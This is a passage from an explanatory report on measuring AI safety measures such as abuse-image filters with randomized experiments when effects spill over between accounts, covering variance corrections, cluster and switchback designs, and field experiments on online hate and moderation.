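Sävje's main remedy is to list the pairs of accounts whose specification errors might be related and treat them as if the company could never observe them together. The company still calculates τ̂² from all the data, but when it estimates τ², it replaces the products for the suspected pairs with squares, as it already does for impossible pairs. This moves those pairs out of B₄ and into B₂ and B₃, which can only raise the estimate. If the list includes every pair with related errors, the variance estimator is conservative again.

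The size of the drawback depends on how many pairs the company has to list. In the supplier example, it would have to list all 50 million pairs of users, not just those that include the supplier, because the problem comes from pairs of users who depend on the same account, even if they have never met.

The remedy works better if the users fall into separate groups. Suppose the same 10,000 users form 200 groups of 50, and each group has its own supplier with an independent coin flip. The company then needs to list only the 245,000 pairs within groups. The next table compares the two cases. The reported standard error is the square root of the average variance estimate.

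| | True standard error | Reported, no pairs listed | Reported, suspected pairs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier for everyone | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.122 |
| 200 groups, each with a supplier | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 0.0086 |

With 200 groups, the corrected interval is about 2.4 times as wide as it should be but still useful. For the expected exposure effect of 0.05, a typical interval would run from 0.033 to 0.067. If no pairs were listed, the typical interval would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

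With one supplier for everyone, the corrected variance estimate is too large on average, as guaranteed, but the intervals are not usable. If the supplier has the filter, the corrected standard error is about 0.17, and the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.44. If the supplier does not have the filter, all the outcomes and their squares are zero, so the company again reports an effect of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Half of the intervals miss the expected exposure effect.

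Sävje mentions intervals based on Chebyshev's inequality as a last resort when the estimate does not follow a bell curve. The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so an interval of 4.47 standard errors on either side of the estimate covers the average at least 95% of the time. But the company still needs a reasonable standard error, because a standard error estimated at zero gives an interval with no width.

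If a company can't tell exactly which pairs to list, Sävje suggests listing those where the dependence is likely to be strongest. The estimator can stay conservative if the remaining errors are small, because B₁, B₂ and B₃ often leave a large margin. Sävje and colleagues instead multiply the ordinary variance estimate by an inflation factor based on how much interference there might be.

If the company has several plausible records of who is linked to whom, such as messages, shared devices and payment cards, it can also compare them. Weinstein and Nevo (2023), in *Causal inference with misspecified network interference structure*, derive a limit on the bias from using the wrong network, which depends on how much the assumed and true networks differ in the exposure probabilities they produce. An assumed network with many wrong links may therefore add little bias if it gives accounts similar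 chances of each exposure to those under the true network. The paper also proposes an estimator that uses several networks at once.

A company that could list every suspected pair could often write a correct mapping instead. Sävje's reason for keeping the simpler mapping is that its effect may be easier to interpret. The company can then use its detailed knowledge only for the standard error. But even a correct mapping would not help much with a single supplier. If the labels recorded whether the supplier has the filter, every user would still depend on the same coin flip, so the test would provide little more information about the supplier's role than that one flip can.

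Changing the design is a better solution here. Sävje suggests choosing a design under which only one of the possible market-wide states is likely to occur, or dividing the market into isolated parts. If the company can identify likely suppliers, it can filter all of them before the test begins and randomize only the other accounts. Each user's filter then prevents 0.1 harms in every draw, and the ordinary standard error is conservative again. The estimate also better reflects a full launch, which would filter the suppliers too.

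### Simulations with the wrong network

Conservative estimators can also work when the exposure mapping is badly wrong, as Harshaw and colleagues found in simulations on the school anti-conflict data. They replaced a random 20% of the recorded friendships with random new ones within each school, and 50% in a more severe version. They treated the altered network as the true one but analyzed the data using the original. If the analysis gave a student the wrong label, the simulation doubled the student's outcome.

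The results below are for the effect of taking part in the program with no participating friends, compared with attending a school without the program. The excess is a percentage of the true variance. The optimized columns cover the four versions of the tighter variance bound.

| Outcomes | Aronow and Samii's excess, correct network | Aronow and Samii's excess, half the links wrong | Optimized excess, half wrong | Optimized 95% intervals containing the true effect, half wrong |
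|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 405% | 361% | 2–9% | 95.5–96.6% |
| Two recorded outcomes mixed | 278% | 289% | 55–62% | 95.4–96.4% |
| Disciplinary record | 204% | 217% | 6% | 91.7–92.0% |
| Wearing a wristband | 86% | 100% | 4% | 91.1–91.4% |

Even with half of the links wrong, Aronow and Samii's estimator and all the optimized ones stayed conservative on average. Aronow and Samii's intervals contained the true effect in at least 99% of draws, but for two outcomes the optimized intervals contained it in only 91% to 92%. With 20% of the links wrong, coverage was at or very near 95% throughout.

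Harshaw and colleagues attribute the shortfall to bias in the effect estimate, not to an undersized standard error. They checked whether the intervals covered the effect under the true network, but the estimator is unbiased for the expected exposure effect under the assumed network. Wrong friendships can mislabel students only in schools with the program, so the doubling raises the average on only one side of the comparison. This creates an apparent effect even for outcomes with no true effect. The invented outcomes are centered near zero, so doubling some of them hardly changes the average, which probably explains why coverage held up for them.

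These simulations are encouraging for a company whose contact list has many scattered mistakes, because random missing links give different students different errors, which largely cancel out in a big test. The simulations did not include anything like a supplier, a shared outlet or a retrained model, which would affect thousands of accounts in the same way in the same draw. Harshaw and colleagues expect that some forms of misspecification would make the variance estimate too small.

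The safety margin also varies widely. For the invented outcomes, a missed spillover would have to make the true variance about five times as large to exceed Aronow and Samii's average estimate, assuming the estimate did not change. For the wristband outcome, less than a doubling would be enough, and with the best optimized bound the margin is only about 3%. The supplier example has no margin because its mapping creates no impossible pairs of users, and the missed spillover multiplies the true variance by several thousand.

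A company could run a harsher version of this check before a test. Using past data, it could pick a few accounts with many followers, assume that the filter works for their followers only when those accounts have it too, and redraw the assignment thousands of times. If the spread of the estimates is much larger than the reported standard errors, the company should change the design.

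## When a spillover reaches everyone, or people outside the experiment

A company that identifies a hidden supplier can redesign the test around that account, but this doesn't work when a safety measure changes something every account shares, or when the harm falls on people who aren't in the company's records.

### Nobody left to compare

Suppose a company switches on a new refusal policy for all its users on the same day. Every account then has zero probability of being at baseline. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator would have to divide by that probability, so the company gets neither an estimate nor a standard error. It can compare the weeks before and after the launch, but only by assuming that nothing else changed. That assumption may be wrong if, for example, the company tightened the policy during a wave of abuse, since the wave might have subsided anyway.

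A single coin flip for the whole service would satisfy positivity, but the test would have only one observation, however many accounts there are. The earlier filter cuts abusive images from 10 to 4 a week per 100 accounts when everyone has it. If the coin flip assigns the filter, the company observes 4, divides by one half and reports an effect of +8. Otherwise it observes 10 and reports −20. These average −6, the correct global effect. If the company treats the whole service as one unit, Aronow and Samii's standard error is 8 or 20, while the true one is 14. The variance estimate is still conservative, averaging 232 against a true variance of 196.

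A retrained model can cause the same trouble when only half of the accounts have the filter. Suppose the company retrains the model on everyone's pooled logs, and the new model refuses more requests as more accounts get the filter. If a share s of accounts has the filter, every 100 accounts make 10 − 6s images, whether or not they have it. In a test on half of the accounts, both groups make 7 images per 100 accounts, so comparing them gives zero, although the global effect is −6. A mapping that recorded the retrained model would give every account the same label in any one draw, so exposed and baseline accounts could never appear together.

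Sävje and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each outcome equals the number of treated units. If exactly 500 of 1,000 accounts are treated, every outcome is 500, whichever accounts are chosen. The difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated accounts is therefore always zero, and so is its usual standard error. Yet treating an account adds 1 to its own outcome, and treating all the accounts rather than none would raise every outcome by 1,000.

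Retraining also breaks limited dependence, because each account's treatment affects the log and the log affects everybody. Sävje and colleagues call two units interference dependent if at least one treatment affects both, as is true of every pair here. They prove that if the average number of dependent partners grows in proportion to the size of the experiment, then under any design there are outcomes for which the usual estimators do not converge to the EATE, the average effect of an account's own filter. The error may be small if each account shifts the model only slightly, but it is large if the model learns a refusal only from the logs of one prolific account, because everyone's outcome then depends on that account's random assignment.

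Harm to non-users is harder to notice. The estimator has no term for a person without an account, even when randomization, positivity and limited dependence all hold. If refused users take six requests per 100 accounts to another company's service each week, the first company records six fewer images per 100 accounts and may report a narrow interval around −6, while the people in the images are no better off. Even a bipartite analysis, which treats accounts and measures outcomes for the people depicted, would not detect this unless the company also counted images on other services.

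### Why more accounts do not help

If the company assumes nothing about who affects whom, it can't learn anything about a full launch from a half-and-half test. Each account could behave one way when half of the others have the filter and completely differently when all of them do. Basse and Airoldi (2017) formalize this intuition in two theorems in *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing*.

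According to one paper, if a design never treats everyone and never leaves everyone untreated, no estimator of the global effect is unbiased for all possible outcomes. Assigning treatment by independent coin flips technically avoids this problem, since all the coins could land the same way. But with 20 accounts and no outside information such as predictions, the only unbiased estimator is zero in all but two of the 1,048,576 possible draws. In those two, it multiplies the average outcome by 1,048,576.

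The other theorem also covers biased estimators. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, then for any estimator and any number of accounts, there are outcomes for which the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true effect) is at least M²/8. For accounts that make between 0 and 10 images, this is a typical error of at least 3.5 images. Without interference, an even split of a million accounts would have a standard error of at most 0.02 images. Because the bound doesn't depend on the number of accounts, no estimator is consistent, meaning guaranteed to approach the true effect as the experiment grows. These are worst-case results, so a particular estimate may be close to the truth, but the company can't tell from the data whether it is.

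Basse and Airoldi's lower bound applies to designs that assign each unit by coin flip or treat a fixed number of units. In *Minimax Designs and Estimators for Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, Karwa and Airoldi (2026) obtain a more general result that covers every possible design and estimator. If every account can affect every other, no single random assignment can show both what happens when everyone has the filter and what happens when nobody does. They prove that in that case, for outcomes between −1 and 1, the worst-case mean squared error is at least 1. If outcomes instead range from 0 to 10 images, the worst-case root mean squared error is at least 5, which is half of the largest possible effect.

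Further assumptions are therefore unavoidable, and assuming that effects pass only between contacts may not be enough. Basse and Airoldi study random networks in which every pair of N accounts is linked with the same probability. They treat each account with probability one half and use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. If the linking probability is below 1/N, so that the average account has less than one contact, the expected variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If the linking probability is at least 1/√N, the variance grows without limit as N increases. That threshold is an average of about 100 contacts per account for 10,000 accounts, and about 1,000 for a million accounts.

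### Multiplying the variance when the links are unknown

A company may not know which accounts affect which, but still have some idea of how many accounts one treatment can reach. Sävje and colleagues use such a number to enlarge the ordinary variance estimate, which treats accounts as independent. As each account's outcome becomes dependent on those of more accounts, the ordinary estimate's safety margin shrinks relative to the true variance, and the dependence can make the estimate too small.

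To calculate the correction, the analyst counts each account's interference-dependent partners, including the account itself. The analyst can then multiply the variance by the average count, the maximum count, or the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which lies between the two. The matrix has a row and a column for each account, with a 1 for every dependent pair and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is the most that multiplying by the matrix can stretch a vector.

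The table gives the three factors for 10,000 users.

| Who depends on whom | Average | Largest eigenvalue | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users share one supplier, the rest are independent | 2.0 | 100 | 100 |
| One user is affected by 100 others, the rest are independent | 1.02 | 11 | 101 |
| 200 groups of 50, each with its own supplier | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One supplier for everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

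The standard error grows in proportion to the square root of the factor. The average is safe only if all accounts contribute about equally to the variance. If the 100 users who share a supplier are also the most abusive, a factor of 2.0 is far too small. The eigenvalue and the maximum both protect against this, and the eigenvalue is never larger than the maximum.

The method works well for the 200 groups. The ordinary standard error is typically 0.0010, and multiplying it by √50 gives 0.0071, about twice the true value of 0.0036. The company needs to know only that no supplier serves more than 50 of the users, not which users share a supplier.

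With one supplier for everyone, the factor of 10,000 multiplies the standard error by 100. If the supplier has the filter, the standard error rises from 0.0014 to 0.14, compared with a true value of 0.05. Half of the time, the supplier does not have it. Every recorded benefit is then zero and the standard error stays at zero, so the company would still report no effect and no uncertainty.

This does not contradict the theorem, because its conditions fail here. For the eigenvalue and the maximum, the theorem requires either that the factor be small compared with the square root of the product of N and the average count, or that the average count be small compared with N and the accounts' own effects not all shrink toward zero. With one supplier, the factor, the average count and N are all 10,000, so neither condition holds.

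The company can also use the factors for a sensitivity analysis. If an estimate is 10 ordinary standard errors from zero, its 95% interval excludes zero for any factor up to about 26. The company can then judge whether one treatment could plausibly link more than about 26 accounts. However, these estimators assume independent assignment and a large test, and they measure the uncertainty of the EATE rather than the global effect.

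### Intervals without a bell curve

Even with a correct standard error, the usual 95% interval is misleading if the estimates do not follow a bell curve. The Chebyshev interval avoids this assumption by extending 4.47 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. For any distribution with a finite variance, at most 1/k² of the estimates can lie k or more standard errors from their average, and 1/k² is 5% when k is √20, or about 4.47. The Chebyshev interval is 2.3 times as wide as the usual one, so a company would need about five times as many accounts to get the same width.

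Sävje and colleagues prove that the extra width is sometimes necessary. Even if the average number of dependent partners stays limited, a few accounts with about √N partners (1,000 for a million accounts) can produce a distribution for which no shorter interval is safe. The ordinary interval is justified if the largest number of partners for any account grows more slowly than the fourth root of N (about 32 for a million accounts). They leave open whether a shorter interval would be safe for growth rates between these two.

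For the 200 groups, the Chebyshev interval around an estimate of 0.05 runs from 0.018 to 0.082, so the company can still conclude that the filter helps. When everyone shares one supplier, the interval runs from −0.53 to 0.73 if the supplier has the filter and has zero width if it doesn't.

### Influence that fades with distance

Leung's variance formula, which sums over pairs of accounts within b links of each other, also works under a weaker assumption than a correct exposure mapping. Every account may affect every other, as long as the influence fades with distance in the network. Leung measures this influence by fixing the treatments within s links of an account, redrawing all the others and taking the expected change in the account's outcome. The largest such change for any account must approach zero as s increases.

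This assumption covers imitation that passes from contact to contact. In a common model of peer influence, an account's outcome depends on its own treatment and on β times the average outcome of its contacts, where β is between −1 and 1. A filter on one account then affects its contacts, their contacts and so on. Leung proves that the influence from beyond s links is at most a constant times |β|^s. If β is 0.5, this limit halves with each additional link.

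b must be large enough for the formula to include the dependent pairs, but small enough to keep the variance estimate from becoming erratic. Leung bases b on the average number of links between two accounts, because that number reflects how quickly neighborhoods grow. The remaining excess in the variance estimate is the variance of the effects across accounts, which nobody can estimate even without interference. This extends Neyman's result for crop trials to networks.

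The assumption that influence fades with distance in the network is reasonable for a habit that spreads among friends. It fails for a retrained model, which affects distant accounts as strongly as near ones, and for a supplier missing from the recorded network. Even with a good standard error, the estimate is of an expected exposure effect under the test's design, not of the global effect.

### Tests that need no network

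Randomization tests go back to the statistician Ronald Fisher and require no network, exposure mapping or minimum sample size. For example, a company that sells an AI assistant to eight school districts could switch on a filter in four of them at random, then test the hypothesis that the filter affects nobody, directly or through someone else. If that hypothesis is true, each district would have had the same number of abusive images under any assignment, so the company can calculate the result it would have seen under every other assignment.

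There are 70 ways to choose four districts out of eight. If the four filtered districts have the four lowest counts, only one of the 70 draws produces a difference that large in that direction, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/70, or 1.4%. This calculation is exact even if images cross district borders, because under the hypothesis the filter has no effect that could spill over.

A small probability is evidence that the filter affected someone, but it doesn't establish who was affected, by how much, or whether the effect was good. If the filter reduced abuse equally in all eight districts, the test would probably not detect the reduction.

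Choi (2024) points out in *Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments* that turning such a test into an interval for the size of the effect usually takes extra assumptions. He instead estimates how many people the treatment affects, using a method that assumes nothing about interference and works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an account made any abusive image.

In his example, 50 of 100 participants receive the treatment, and the outcome is "yes" for 40 treated participants and 20 controls. Participants whom the experiment does not affect have fixed outcomes, so random assignment should split them about evenly between the groups. Only 20 controls have a "yes", so at most about 20 of the 40 treated participants with a "yes" can be unaffected. Similarly, only 10 treated participants have a "no", so at most about 10 of the 30 controls with a "no" can be unaffected.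 Even if the other 20 controls and 10 treated participants are all unaffected, that makes at most about 60 unaffected participants and at least about 40 affected ones.

Choi adds one-sided confidence intervals and versions that count only people affected by other people's treatments. A company could use these to show that spillovers are common before it decides which assumptions to make. But the count includes both people the filter helped and people it harmed, and the count has no useful upper limit. Choi constructs a case with the same data in which the treatment affects all 100 participants.

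### Randomizing groups instead of accounts

A company can often do more by changing what it randomizes. Each of the following designs contains some spillovers and lets others through.

| What the company randomizes | Spillover it contains | Spillover it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of linked accounts | Messages and imitation among contacts in the same cluster | Misuse that moves to unlinked accounts |
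| The share filtered in each cluster | The same, while also measuring displacement within the cluster | Misuse that moves to another cluster |
| Regions | Effects on neighbors, including people without accounts | Images and requests that cross borders |
| Time periods | Movement between accounts on the same day | Requests that users postpone until the filter is off |

None of these designs contains the spillover from a model that the company retrains on pooled logs. To contain it, the company has to train a separate model for each arm of the test. In Oh and colleagues' advertising simulation, this worked much better than full data sharing.

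The largest recent comparison of user and cluster randomization comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested changes meant to encourage sharing, such as reordering friends' icons in the sharing panel. They used five kinds of social relationship to divide about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters. Their algorithm groups people who often interact and splits any cluster with more than 250,000 members. They then ran two simultaneous experiments with the same treatment on a 2% sample of users, one randomized by user and the other by cluster.

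| | Users randomized | Clusters randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sent to the sender's own arm, out of those sent to either arm | 49.7% | 90.4% |
| Increase in the number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Increase in the proportion of users who share | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Increase in the proportion of users who send messages | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The estimated effect on shares was more than three times as large in the cluster experiment as in the user experiment. Min and colleagues attribute the gap to spillovers, since a person who receives a video often sends one back, and about half of the recipients in the user experiment were in the control group. An ordinary A/B test could similarly underestimate the effect of a filter whose benefit spreads through sharing.

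The 90.4% overstates how well the clusters contained the spillover because it excludes shares to people outside the experiment, who were about 98% of users. Only 44.7% of all shares stayed within a cluster, and most of the rest presumably went to people without the new features. A full launch would give those people the features too, so even 26.6% may be too low, although nobody knows the true global effect.

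Clustering also makes a test less precise. Two percent of 370 million users is 7.4 million people, but only about 1,500 clusters of average size. Min and colleagues combine clusters into larger buckets and calculate the variance from differences between buckets, because treating members of one cluster as independent would understate the variance. After 28 days, the simple comparison gave an estimated effect of 0.169% on one measure of user retention, with an interval from −0.317% to 0.655%. Adjusting for predictions based on earlier behavior removed 94% of the variance and gave an estimate of 0.122%, with an interval from 0.001% to 0.244%. The adjusted interval only just excludes zero, and Min and colleagues chose day 28 because it was the first day the interval excluded zero.

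### How many clusters to use

Fewer, larger clusters contain more of the spillover but leave fewer independent observations. *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference* (Leung, 2023) derives a rule for choosing the number of clusters in geographic experiments. It compares two health trials with about the same number of participants and clusters. One tested mosquito traps on a Kenyan island, over an area of about 12 by 4 kilometers. The other tested a typhoid vaccine on 38,000 people in an Indian slum of about 1.2 by 0.7 kilometers, where effects could cross cluster boundaries much more easily.

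Researchers often leave out everyone who lives near a boundary. Leung leaves out only people near a cluster in the other arm, so a person on the border between two filtered clusters stays in the analysis. This substantially reduces the bias without making the variance shrink more slowly as the test grows.

The best number of clusters depends on how quickly the spillover fades with distance. Leung assumes that treatments more than a distance r away can change an outcome by at most a constant times r^−γ, so a larger γ means faster fading. If N accounts are spread evenly over a map, clusters of radius r contain about r² accounts each, so there are about k = N/r² clusters. With Leung's exclusions, the squared bias is of order r^−2γ and the variance is of order 1/k. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when k = N^(γ/(γ+1)). For a million accounts, that is about 250,000 clusters of 4 accounts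 if γ is 9, and about 32,000 clusters of 32 if γ is 3.

The rule transfers poorly to online networks. Leung's clusters have to be compact and similar in size, and he warns that clusters based on online friendships would probably violate this when people who live far apart are closely connected. Researchers also have to use knowledge of the particular spillover to determine how quickly it fades. A company may have little such knowledge about displaced misuse, since a refused user can reach another account across the world as easily as one next door.

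### Varying the share of filtered accounts

In a two-stage design, a company first randomizes the share of accounts to filter in each cluster, then chooses the individual accounts at random. Leung defines the indirect effect here as the difference in untreated people's outcomes between clusters with a high share of treated people and clusters with a low share. If the low share is zero, this difference measures the filter's effect on users who do not have it.

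The design can reveal displacement that would look like success in an ordinary A/B test. Suppose refused users switch to unfiltered accounts within their own cluster, and the company uses shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. The table shows images per 100 accounts.

| Share filtered | Filtered accounts | Unfiltered accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | none | 4 |

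Within the 50% clusters, the filter seems to prevent 12 images. Comparing unfiltered accounts across clusters shows that the filter adds 6 images to those accounts, and the last column shows no overall benefit at a share of 50%. The 100% clusters give the correct global effect of −6. If refused users could move to other clusters, the extra images would also appear in the 0% clusters, and the company would no longer have a baseline unaffected by the filter.

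### Regions and time periods

A regional test can include people without accounts, because a company or public agency can count harm by place. For example, a company could randomize a filter across school districts and count reports of fake sexual images of students in each district, whether or not the students use the service.

Wang, Samii and colleagues (2020), in *Design-Based Inference for Spatial Experiments under Unknown Interference*, developed a suitable analysis. For each place that could receive a treatment, they average the outcomes at a given distance around it, then compare these averages between treated and untreated places. Repeating this at several distances shows how the effect changes with distance. A forest conservation program, for example, may reduce logging close to a village and increase it farther away. The estimate at each distance is an average over the treatments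 that other places might receive, so the analyst does not have to specify how the effects combine.

Wang and colleagues prove that a common standard error for spatial data, which allows for dependence between nearby places, is often conservative for these estimates. They also provide a randomization test. But they assume that effects stop at some maximum distance. That assumption could be plausible for rumors between neighboring schools, but not for an image on a public website.

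If the filter has to be the same for everyone at any given moment, the company can run a switchback test, turning the filter on or off for the whole service in randomly chosen periods. While the filter is on, nobody can switch to an unfiltered account within the service. Min and colleagues note that such tests work less well when interactions between users extend from one period into another.

Users might wait until a safety measure is switched off. Suppose the filter blocks 6 of 10 images each week it is on, and users save those requests for the next week, when it is off. The filtered weeks then have 4 images and the others 16, so the comparison gives −12, twice the reduction a permanent filter would achieve. Leaving out the first days after each switch would help if most users try again quickly, but not if the company trained a new model during the filtered weeks and kept using it afterward.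 Precision is also limited, because a year of weekly switches gives 52 observations, however many accounts the service has.

### How precise any design can be

A minimax analysis finds the smallest error that any method can guarantee when outcomes are as unfavorable as possible. Karwa and Airoldi apply this to clusters that do not affect one another. If the company knows the clusters, the best achievable mean squared error for the global effect is inversely proportional to the number of clusters. A million accounts in 1,000 closed workspaces therefore provide about as much information as 1,000 observations.

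If the company designs the test without knowing which accounts belong together, the error can grow by a factor exponential in the cluster size. If it flips a separate coin for each account, a cluster of 10 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being completely filtered. Among 1,000 such clusters, on average about one would be completely filtered and one completely unfiltered, compared with 500 of each if the company had flipped one coin per cluster. Learning the memberships after the test does not increase the number of completely filtered or unfiltered clusters.

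In a connected network, the global effect is harder to estimate than the effect of filtering one account while nobody else has the filter. In *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments*, Kandiros, Harshaw and Sävje (2026) attribute the difference to which outcomes can be observed together in a single random assignment. Estimating the global effect requires one account with only filtered accounts around it and another with none. Two accounts that share a contact can't meet these opposite conditions in the same assignment, so the limit on precision depends on all the accounts within two links.

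For networks whose neighborhoods grow slowly, Karwa and Airoldi find that the best mean squared error is proportional to (d + 1)/N, where d is the average number of contacts per account and N is the number of accounts. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator achieves this rate when the experiment filters clusters of neighboring accounts together. Ignoring constants, a million accounts with 20 contacts each then give about as much precision as 48,000 independent accounts. For a class of networks whose neighborhoods grow quickly, Karwa and Airoldi show only that the rate lies between d/N and (d² + 1)/N, which is equivalent to between about 50,000 and 2,500 independent accounts in this example.

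A cautious company may also limit how many accounts get an untested filter. If at most m accounts are filtered and every account has d contacts, the best rate in a slowly growing network becomes (d + 1)/m. If the company filters no more than 50,000 of its million accounts, the test gives about as much information as 2,400 independent accounts instead of 48,000, because each fully filtered neighborhood takes up 21 of the 50,000.

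The effect on unfiltered users can be much easier to estimate. In *The Conflict Graph Design*, Kandiros, Pipis and colleagues (2025) tailor the randomization to one particular effect. They list the potential outcomes that the effect involves, mark the pairs that no single draw can reveal together and design the randomization around those conflicts. In one example, they estimate how treating a person's few designated contacts affects that person. If few people share a designated contact, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as in an experiment without interference. They also provide conservative standard errors. A company could use this design to estimate how filtering a user's most frequent correspondent affects that user, as long as it records who that correspondent is before the draw.

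## What field experiments have found about spillovers

Researchers have measured spillovers in schools, on social networks and on city streets. The spillovers in each setting resemble only some of the ways an AI safety measure could affect people who are not exposed to it.

### Influence between friends

Aronow and Samii applied their method to the anti-conflict program in 56 American middle schools. At the start of the year, students named up to 10 schoolmates they chose to spend time with, and two students counted as friends if either had named the other. Participants met program staff every two weeks to discuss conflicts at their school and plan ways to help other students. At the end of the year, students reported whether they had worn a wristband that the program issued as a public sign of support.

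The table compares students in the program's schools with students elsewhere. It gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimates in percentage points, with conservative standard errors.

| Student in a program school | Increase in wristband wearing | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-participant, no participating friend | 5.7 | 6.2 | −6.5 to 17.9 |
| Non-participant with a participating friend | 15.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 to 21.1 |
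| Participant, no participating friend | 30.5 | 14.1 | 2.9 to 58.1 |
| Participant with a participating friend | 29.9 | 2.0 | 26.0 to 33.8 |

The program clearly affected non-participants who had a participating friend, by about half as much as it affected participants. Comparing participants with non-participants in the program's schools would therefore have missed much of the benefit. Among students with a participating friend, participants were only 14.5 points ahead of non-participants, half of the program's full effect on participants.

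It is unclear whether the program changed the rest of the school, because the interval for students with no participating friend includes both a fall and a substantial rise. The 15.4 points therefore include both the influence of friends and any change that reached everyone. Subtracting the 5.7 points leaves about 10 for the influence of friends, but this figure is probably less certain than the 15.4.

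The standard errors also depend on the estimator. With the Hájek estimator, the effect on participants with a participating friend is almost the same, at 30.7 points, but its standard error rises from 2.0 to 4.9. The large-sample theory behind the intervals relies on having many schools, and there were only 56.

Almost nobody in the other schools wore the wristband, as one would expect, since the program issued it. The experiment therefore shows that visible support for the program spread between friends, but wristband wearing doesn't measure how much conflict fell.

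This kind of influence could also occur with AI services whose output other people see, such as Grok's public replies on X. It is less likely with a private chatbot, because a user's friends can't see when a filter refuses a request. The program also encouraged participants to help other students, which a filter does not do.

### Weaker ties on social media

Jahani and colleagues looked for influence between users in their trial on X in Nigeria. They studied 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate at least twice, in 4,253 clusters. For 20 weeks from November 2023, users in the treatment group could receive a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate.

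Users in the treatment group made 2.5% fewer hateful posts than control users (p = 0.032). X showed the video to only 45.8% of the treatment group, which implies a reduction of about 5.5% among those who received it. The treatment group also posted 4.6% less overall, so some of the reduction in hateful posts may reflect less posting.

Jahani and colleagues used Aronow and Samii's conservative variance for this direct effect. Because they randomly flipped assignments within clusters, any two users could receive any combination of treatments, and the only products of outcomes that could never be observed were those between a user's own two outcomes. But they assumed no interference between participants, so their standard error accounts for shared assignments within a cluster and not for spillovers.

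A separate test for spillovers compared untreated users whose contacts were mostly treated with untreated users whose contacts were mostly untreated. "Mostly" meant at least 70% of a user's recorded ties, weighted by how often they interacted. There was no statistically significant difference (p = 0.77). The test used a Hájek estimator and a different standard error, which allows for correlation between users who are close in the network.

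This is weak evidence that users do not influence each other, because the participants had little contact. Only 3.39% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants. About 78% of the accounts a participant reposted in one month did not reappear in the next, so a list of contacts from before the campaign could soon be out of date. An AI company that defines exposure from old message logs might likewise miss the contacts who matter during the test.

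In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users then posted less toxic content themselves, which supports the first step of a spillover that could also benefit their readers. A filter that reduces how many abusive AI images people see might similarly reduce how many they request.

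### Audiences and targets outside the experiment

In the Nigerian trial, Jahani and colleagues also measured 400 accounts outside the experiment, each of which had received at least 37% of its reposts from participants. Random assignment determined how much of each account's audience was treated. If treated users stopped reposting an account's hateful posts, other people might see and repost them less too.

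The table shows the estimated effect of raising the treated share of an account's audience by one percentage point.

| Outcome for the outside account | Among participants | Among non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts reposted | −2.9% (p = 0.019) | −2.1% (p = 0.075) |
| Earlier reposters of its hate who stopped | +5.4% (p = 0.013) | +4.5% (p = 0.025) |

The non-participants never received the video, so any effect on them is a spillover. Jahani and colleagues calculated the p-values by redrawing the assignment 10,000 times. This accounts for the clusters without a formula for the standard error, but the estimated effect sizes still depend on the assumption that every additional percentage point has the same effect.

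The evidence that non-participants reposted less hate is suggestive at best. When Jahani and colleagues used the 200 most exposed accounts instead of 400, the estimate was −1.9% with a p-value of 0.25. They also calculate that the campaign reduced hateful reposts of the outside accounts by about 53% on average, but this assumes that the straight-line relationship holds down to an audience with no treated users.

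They suspect that X's ranking system caused the spillover by showing posts to fewer people after treated users engaged with them less. If so, the system would also have shown those posts to fewer control users, and the comparison between treated and control users would understate the campaign's effect. The same could happen with AI images that users post on a ranked feed, but not in a private chat, which has no audience.

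Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, studied the people whom hateful posts attacked. In July and August 2020, he collected 6,148 tweets, almost all of which contained a slur about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Within three weeks, Twitter removed 3.5% of the reported tweets and 2.1% of the others. Reporting had no significant effect on how much the people who posted the tweets used Twitter or how much hate they posted.

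Most of the tweets were replies, and annotators classified 87% of the replies as attacks. Over the next three weeks, people attacked by tweets in the reporting group spent 0.65 hours more posting and liking than people attacked by tweets in the control group, an increase of 13.4% (p = 0.008). The analysis is bipartite because the treatment applies to tweets and the outcome is measured on their targets. Its ordinary robust standard errors treat the tweets as independent, so they would need correcting if many tweets attacked the same people.

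It is hard to attribute the whole effect to tweet removals, because reporting raised the removal rate by only 1.4 percentage points. To account for the whole increase, each removal would have had to add about 46 hours to its target's activity over three weeks, whereas the average target in the control group was active for only about five hours. The effect of reporting on removals was also smaller for replies than for the full sample, and not significant for attacks.

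Jiménez-Durán suggests another explanation, that Twitter may have temporarily locked some of the attackers' accounts and then informed targets who had reported the same tweets. He could not observe such locks. In a separate survey experiment, he told 3,027 Twitter users different figures for how often Twitter acts against hate speech. The higher figure did not change how much money they wanted to leave social media for a week, so there is no sign that ordinary users valued the stricter moderation.

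The people in AI-generated images might similarly benefit when a company acts on a report. But time on Twitter is a poor measure of harm, since a target might spend more time there out of relief or because an argument continued.

### Crime that moves to another street

Police face a version of the displacement problem when they add patrols to "hot spots", the streets with the most crime. The extra patrols may deter offenders or push them to nearby streets. Two large experiments in Colombia tested this. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) reports the one in Bogotá, and *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment* (Collazos, García and colleagues) reports the one in Medellín. US National Academies slides on both experiments give the main results for Medellín.

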